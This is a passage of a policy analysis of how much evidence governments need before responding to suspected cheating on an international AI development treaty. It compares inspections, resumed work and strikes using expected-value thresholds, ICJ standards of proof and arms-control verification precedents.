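False accusations can make other governments ignore a later accusation that is true. Some of this distrust would be reasonable. Suppose governments are 90 percent confident that inspectors wrongly flag only 5 percent of compliant countries, but think there is a 10 percent chance that the figure is 20 percent. If they see a 1 percent chance that a country is violating the agreement, a positive check raises their estimate to about 12 percent. If the next ten reviews of compliant countries produce three false alarms, governments should conclude that the 20 percent figure is probably correct. A positive check would then raise a 1 percent estimate to only about 6 percent.

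If everyone had known the true error rate from the start, false alarms at that rate would not have changed anyone's mind. Most of the avoidable damage therefore comes from claiming too much certainty. Britain's 2013 vote on Syria is probably the best example of a mistaken claim hurting a later one.

An accuser that punishes an innocent country also makes its promises less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that such promises depend on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. Pauly describes survey experiments by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro in which a reputation for breaking past bargains made a state's later promises less believable. Surveys can't show how a cabinet would behave in a crisis, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

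False accusations may also reduce the penalty for cheating. Finke thinks that if no member of an agreement could switch off another's AI hardware, members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An accusation does less damage to a cheat's reputation when accusations are common and usually wrong. In the deterrence condition, S would fall as f rose.

### Accusation as a way out

A government that wants to leave an agreement may find it useful to accuse someone else of breaking it. Pauly notes that states determined to go to war sometimes negotiate insincerely so that the other side gets the blame. A false accusation could also shift the blame for a government that wanted to resume AI development, especially if concern for its reputation was the main thing holding it back.

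Treaties already make this possible. Finke reviews clauses that let a member withdraw if it names the "extraordinary events" that made it do so, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members may disagree about whether a withdrawal was legitimate. For example, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal.

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a sample he cites have a notice period that short. Four months would give the remaining members some time to restart their own programmes. But a government could claim that its rival was already cheating and that it was too dangerous to wait.

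In Gan's example, a country that valued the agreement would rarely gain from such a trick. Restarting would beat cooperation only if the rival answered too late at least 68 percent of the time, which seems unlikely when the accuser restarts in the open. The trick is more attractive to a government that has stopped valuing the agreement, perhaps after an election or a research breakthrough. With an 87 percent chance of a genuine false alarm within ten years, such a government might be able to wait for one instead of inventing evidence. Honest accusers would suffer too, because an innocent country could reasonably suspect that any accusation was an excuse to restart.

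### If missing a project would be worse

Someone can acknowledge all these harms and still favour a low standard of evidence. A broken agreement, or even a limited war, may seem minor compared with a superintelligence that kills everyone or gives one state permanent control. People with MIRI's view of the danger have especially strong reason to argue this way.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't settle the question, because a false accusation can bring about the same catastrophe by restarting the race. Let p be the chance that the finding is true, x the chance that an unanswered violation would lead to the catastrophe, and s the chance that the response would prevent it. Let b be the chance that the response destroys the agreement, and u the extra risk of the same catastrophe in the race that follows. Acting reduces the total risk when

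psx > bu

The loss from the catastrophe appears on both sides, so it cancels out. This is the symmetry objection again, but here the two risks can be compared. In Gan's game the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, so u is 30 percent. These probabilities, like the others in the next table, are illustrative.

| Finding is true (p) | Violation would lead to catastrophe (x) | Response works (s) | Risk removed | Highest acceptable chance of destroying the agreement (b) |
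|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 50% | 0.75% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 50% | 80% | 6% | 20% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 50% |
| 77% | 10% | 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 77% | 50% | 80% | 31% | any |

At 15 percent, a response that is more likely than not to destroy the agreement fails this test, even if the violation would certainly lead to catastrophe and the response would certainly prevent it. After a second positive check, a reliable response to a dangerous project passes whatever happens to the agreement. At 15 percent, a response also passes if it is very unlikely to destroy the agreement, which may be true of an inspection but is hard to believe of an air strike. A more dangerous race makes the test stricter. Gan's separate model of AI development gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 percent in a three-year mutual pause, which lowers the limit on the chance of destroying the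 agreement from 50 percent to about 19 percent.

The calculation changes for a government that fears its rival's victory much more than a race, because the two losses no longer cancel. Suppose a response removes 6 percent of the risk of the rival's victory, as in the second row, and has a 50 percent chance of destroying the agreement. Acting is worthwhile if the rival's victory would be at least 8.3 times as bad as returning to a race.

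How bad it would be to lose the race is partly a military question. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country could still deter invasion and resist coercion by a rival with far better AI. He objects to debates in which people can credit a future AI with any power the laws of physics allow, because the only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research at once. If he is right, losing would be bad for the United States or China but probably survivable, and a ratio above eight is hard to defend. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten the world on their own. For people who mainly fear such systems, a race is dangerous whoever wins it, so the test in which the loss cancels out is the right one.

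## Matching the response to the evidence

A government with a 15 percent suspicion has options between ignoring it and launching an attack, such as asking for an inspection or restarting AI work that it had halted. Each response has its own action threshold.

### Three responses to one suspicion

Suppose a hidden AI project would cause a loss of 100 if nobody acted. The table applies the formula K/(sG) to three invented responses.

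| Response | Cost K | Chance of success s | Threshold | Expected gain at 1% | At 15% | At 77% | If certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.2 | 4.4 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Resume one's own halted work | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | −4.5 | 2.5 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| Strike the suspected site | 40 | 0.8 | 50% | −39.2 | −28.0 | 21.6 | 40.0 |

At a 1 percent probability, only the inspection request is worthwhile. At 15 percent, resuming work is worthwhile too, and at 77 percent all three responses are. Officials therefore cannot say whether evidence is good enough until they know which response it has to justify.

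A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but may still be worse than an alternative. In this example, resuming work beats requesting an inspection only if the probability that the project exists is above about 25 percent, and a strike is never the best choice, even if the project certainly exists. The case for a strike weakens further once a government has already responded in another way. If resuming work has halved the expected loss, a strike with an independent 80 percent chance of success prevents 40 of the remaining 50. The strike costs 40, so it breaks even if the project certainly exists and is worse than not striking if there is any doubt.

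A country loses little by resuming if the restart is limited and the other country tolerates it. In Gan's game, where a restart ends all cooperation, the threshold was 79 percent.

### When to pay for more evidence

More evidence is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. Suppose another independent check flags 90 percent of cheats and 5 percent of compliant countries. If resuming work is worthwhile when the probability of cheating is above 10 percent, this check can change the decision only when the starting estimate is between about 0.6 and 51 percent. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the estimate under 10 percent, and above it, even a clean result leaves the estimate over 10 percent. For a strike, which has a threshold of 50 percent, the range is about 5 to 90 percent. A government that is 77 percent sure of cheating should therefore check again before striking,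 if it has time, although it already has enough evidence to resume work.

At 15 percent, resuming immediately has an expected gain of 2.5. Waiting for another check and resuming only if it is positive raises the expected gain to 5.9, so the check is worth up to 3.4.

Delay reduces this advantage if it makes the response less likely to work. If the check itself involves a loss of 0.1, acting on the first result is better only if waiting would cut the chance that resuming succeeds from 50 percent to below 26 percent.

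### How courts and treaties set the bar

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between countries, requires stronger proof of graver charges. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States argued that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms were self-defence. The judges found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine which damaged an American warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the claim of self-defence. Writing in the same case, Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be in the evidence". The legal paper *Annexe 4* (2015), which quotes her, adds that it is far from clear when a charge becomes grave enough to raise the standard.

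In its *Judgment of 31 January 2024*, the International Court of Justice decided that Ukraine's claims about the financing of terrorism did not need a heightened standard of proof. For genocide, it requires evidence that is "fully conclusive", according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). When judges infer the intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct, it must also be the only reasonable inference. On November 19, 2026, nine judges found that the evidence against Myanmar met this test. Six judges applying the same standard dissented, and Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that they questioned whether the evidence of intent was strong enough.

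The amount of evidence needed depends on both the harm of condemning an innocent country and the harm that acting would prevent. A court ruling on past killings can prevent little by accepting weak evidence, whereas a government may still be able to stop a covert project. This difference helps explain why Cheney's rule requires less evidence for a graver danger, which seems to be the opposite of the court's approach.

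The court also accepts weaker evidence when it is trying to prevent harm. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists the phase of the proceedings as one factor in the standard of proof. In 2020, nearly seven years before its judgment, the court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts. To issue such an order, judges need to find only that the rights claimed are plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Obeying it would have been a small burden for an innocent country.

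The law of self-defence adds a test of timing. After British forces destroyed the American steamboat *Caroline* in 1837, Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still cite this standard when assessing strikes made before an attack arrives, though they disagree about whether the UN Charter permits such strikes at all.

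Imminence is partly a substitute for a standard of evidence, because an attack that is about to happen usually involves visible preparations and leaves no time for another check. Covert weapons may give no such signs, as the White House argued in 2002. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed a broader test of imminence that includes the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether there will be another chance to act effectively with less harm. These factors are close to p, G and the value of waiting, but Bethlehem set no numerical threshold. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues for one explicit and consistent standard for proving that an armed attack has occurred. That would help with a case like *Oil Platforms*, but not with a country that has a hidden data centre and has not yet attacked anyone.

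Arms treaties have procedures for suspicions that are much weaker than a court would accept:

| Procedure | What can start it | What can stop it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian consultative commissions | A question from either side | Nothing, though the answer may be evasive | Regular for decades |
| IAEA special inspection | Information that the agency considers inadequate | The country's refusal | Twice |
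| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | One member's concern about compliance | A three-quarters vote of the treaty's council | Never |

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission where diplomats could privately raise anything that puzzled them without proving a violation. In one early case, the Soviet Union complained about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos during construction. Several later nuclear treaties had similar commissions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1985 study that describes continuing consultation as perhaps the most important form of cooperation between parties to a treaty.

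The IAEA can demand a special inspection without evidence of a bomb if the information from a country isn't adequate for the agency to do its job. Romania invited such an inspection in 1992, after its communist government had fallen. North Korea refused one in 1993 and gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal before it took effect. The agency never demanded a special inspection in Syria over the reactor at al-Kibar.

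Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. Yet *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) acknowledges that no member has ever used this power. A likely reason is that a challenge is a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The power may still deter some cheats, but nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis.

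### Evidence rules in AI proposals

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement. Inspectors would start by asking for clarification, then investigate the site or organisation more intensively. If that failed, they could ask to see material that is normally confidential. In extreme cases they could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. Governments could also impose a partial penalty, so that a country could not escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

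Switching off declared data centres would be expensive and would not stop a project running on hidden chips. It makes sense when the suspicion is that a country is misusing a site inspectors already know about.

MIRI's draft treaty also has several steps, and its text specifies who judges the evidence at each one:

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A concern, including one about an "ambiguous" situation | Any member |
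| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions | A finding that a violation occurred | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Protective Action, up to a military strike | "Credible evidence" of work on superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to begin it | Any member, with a review afterwards |

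The approval rules are in the wrong order, because a country could bomb a suspected data centre on its own judgement but could send inspectors there only if both the United States and China agreed. The council must also find a violation before calling for sanctions, whereas a single member needs only credible evidence to strike. Review after a strike offers limited protection, because the council acts by consensus and either power could presumably block a ruling against itself.

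Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a country from taking action it considers necessary for its security. They think explicit rules make deterrence clearer and help prevent abuse, and they chose short deadlines in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling before attacking. These are good reasons to regulate strikes, but not to make inspections harder to approve. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they could also copy its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

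Another clause lowers the standard for a strike. If AI development breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, members must assume that its aim is superintelligence, so a violator cannot plead harmless intentions. The main limit is 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Evidence of a fairly modest illegal training run can therefore count as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, although the modest run would do far less harm.

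Finke proposes a more limited, five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely expand. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could leave early, on four months' notice, because of "extraordinary events".

The member would decide for itself whether such events had occurred, and the events need not involve cheating. In 2002, for example, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it wanted protection from terrorists and rogue states. Finke rates this kind of clause low on both accuracy and verifiability. He includes it mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he would leave it out if there were no such country.

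Withdrawal under Finke's plan amounts to a government resuming its own work, so a fairly low standard of evidence is reasonable if the restart does not provoke a wider race. The four-month notice period is still a long wait. If the breakout time were 4.4 months, a government would have to give notice within about 12 days of the start of a violation to withdraw in time, long before a quarterly check could reveal the violation.

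Under MIRI's draft, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that others may still attack it if it pursues superintelligence. Governments could not lawfully restart their own work in response to suspected cheating, which leaves them fewer options between an inspection and a strike. On MIRI's view, superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, so joining the race would not prevent the disaster and resuming work would be unjustified however likely the cheating was.

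### Ways to widen the response window

Governments can gain time by detecting violations sooner, preparing their responses or leaving a cheat with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times faster usually costs about that many times as much. If the price of each check fell by two-thirds, inspectors could therefore replace quarterly checks with monthly ones on the same budget. Extra speed eventually matters less, because saving a few hours helps little if diplomats need days to discuss the result.

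Security features in chips, or devices that record the traffic between chips, may make monitoring cheaper. Baker and colleagues warn that these methods will probably be easy to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could begin sooner. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards might encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm a claim.

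Governments can respond faster if they agree on procedures and build equipment in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's declared clusters. Another option is a lock that stops a chip working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. These measures would help most if a country openly abandoned the treaty. They would not affect hidden chips without locks, and a country might fear that its rival would use the switches without good cause. A country can also save time by keeping its own laboratories ready to restart, but a rival may see this as preparation for cheating.

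Reducing hidden computing power gives inspectors longer to find a project, but better algorithms can cancel the gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to eliminate two-thirds of the hidden chips every year to keep a cheater from becoming more capable.

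This is why MIRI wants to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Such a ban would be hard to verify because many new algorithms can be developed on only a few chips, and Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable. He expects a ban to reduce research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people would fear punishment and investors would leave, but he calls the figure speculative.

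A wider window gives leaders more chances to learn whether the probability is above or below the example's strike threshold of 50 percent, but it does not change that threshold.

### Where this approach could fail

The lower steps take time. Under the deadlines in MIRI's draft, about six days could pass before an inspection begins, plus the time the council needs to agree. That might barely fit into the 12 days left after the first quarterly check in the 4.4-month case.

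Governments don't have to take the steps one at a time. They can request an inspection while preparing to resume their own work, and a government that already has strong evidence can skip the request for clarification. But if governments have only a few days to respond, no series of steps will work, and they can't strike a site they haven't located. An agreement would then have to prevent violations, for example with chips that cannot perform forbidden training.

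A cheat can also use these procedures to gain time. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that appeared to break the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet diplomats insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did little harm because the radar was unfinished, but a similar delay could give a hidden AI project enough time to finish.

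Deadlines help because a refusal to meet them is evidence. Suppose 80 percent of cheating countries would refuse an inspection, and 10 percent of innocent countries would refuse to protect military secrets. A refusal would raise the estimated probability that a country is cheating from 15 percent to 59 percent. If 40 percent of innocent countries would refuse, the probability would rise only to 26 percent. Governments can therefore learn more from a refusal if inspections are safe for innocent countries, for instance if inspectors report only whether they found a violation.

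Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could presume a violation whenever a country refuses to cooperate. This would be a mistake unless the agreement allowed for other motives for refusing. North Korea at first refused free access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be mostly empty.

MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit. A cheat could use up this quota by creating suspicious signs at harmless sites. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping some visits in reserve.

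The hardest problem is that early steps may commit a government to later ones. A leader who publicly demands an inspection may feel unable to back down if the inspection is refused or finds nothing. In early 2003, American and British troops gathered near Iraq while inspectors were working there, and the invasion began before the inspectors had finished.

The cost of an early step should include the risk that it leads to a strike. If requesting an inspection has a 5 percent chance of leading the government into a strike that costs 40, the request's expected cost rises from 0.1 to 2.1. If we ignore any benefit from the strike, the probability of the threat needed to justify the request rises from 0.3 to 7 percent.

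Governments can reduce the pressure by raising their first questions privately, as the consultative commissions did. They can also make inspections routine, so that a visit does not imply an accusation. American and Soviet negotiators did this in the START nuclear treaty, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.
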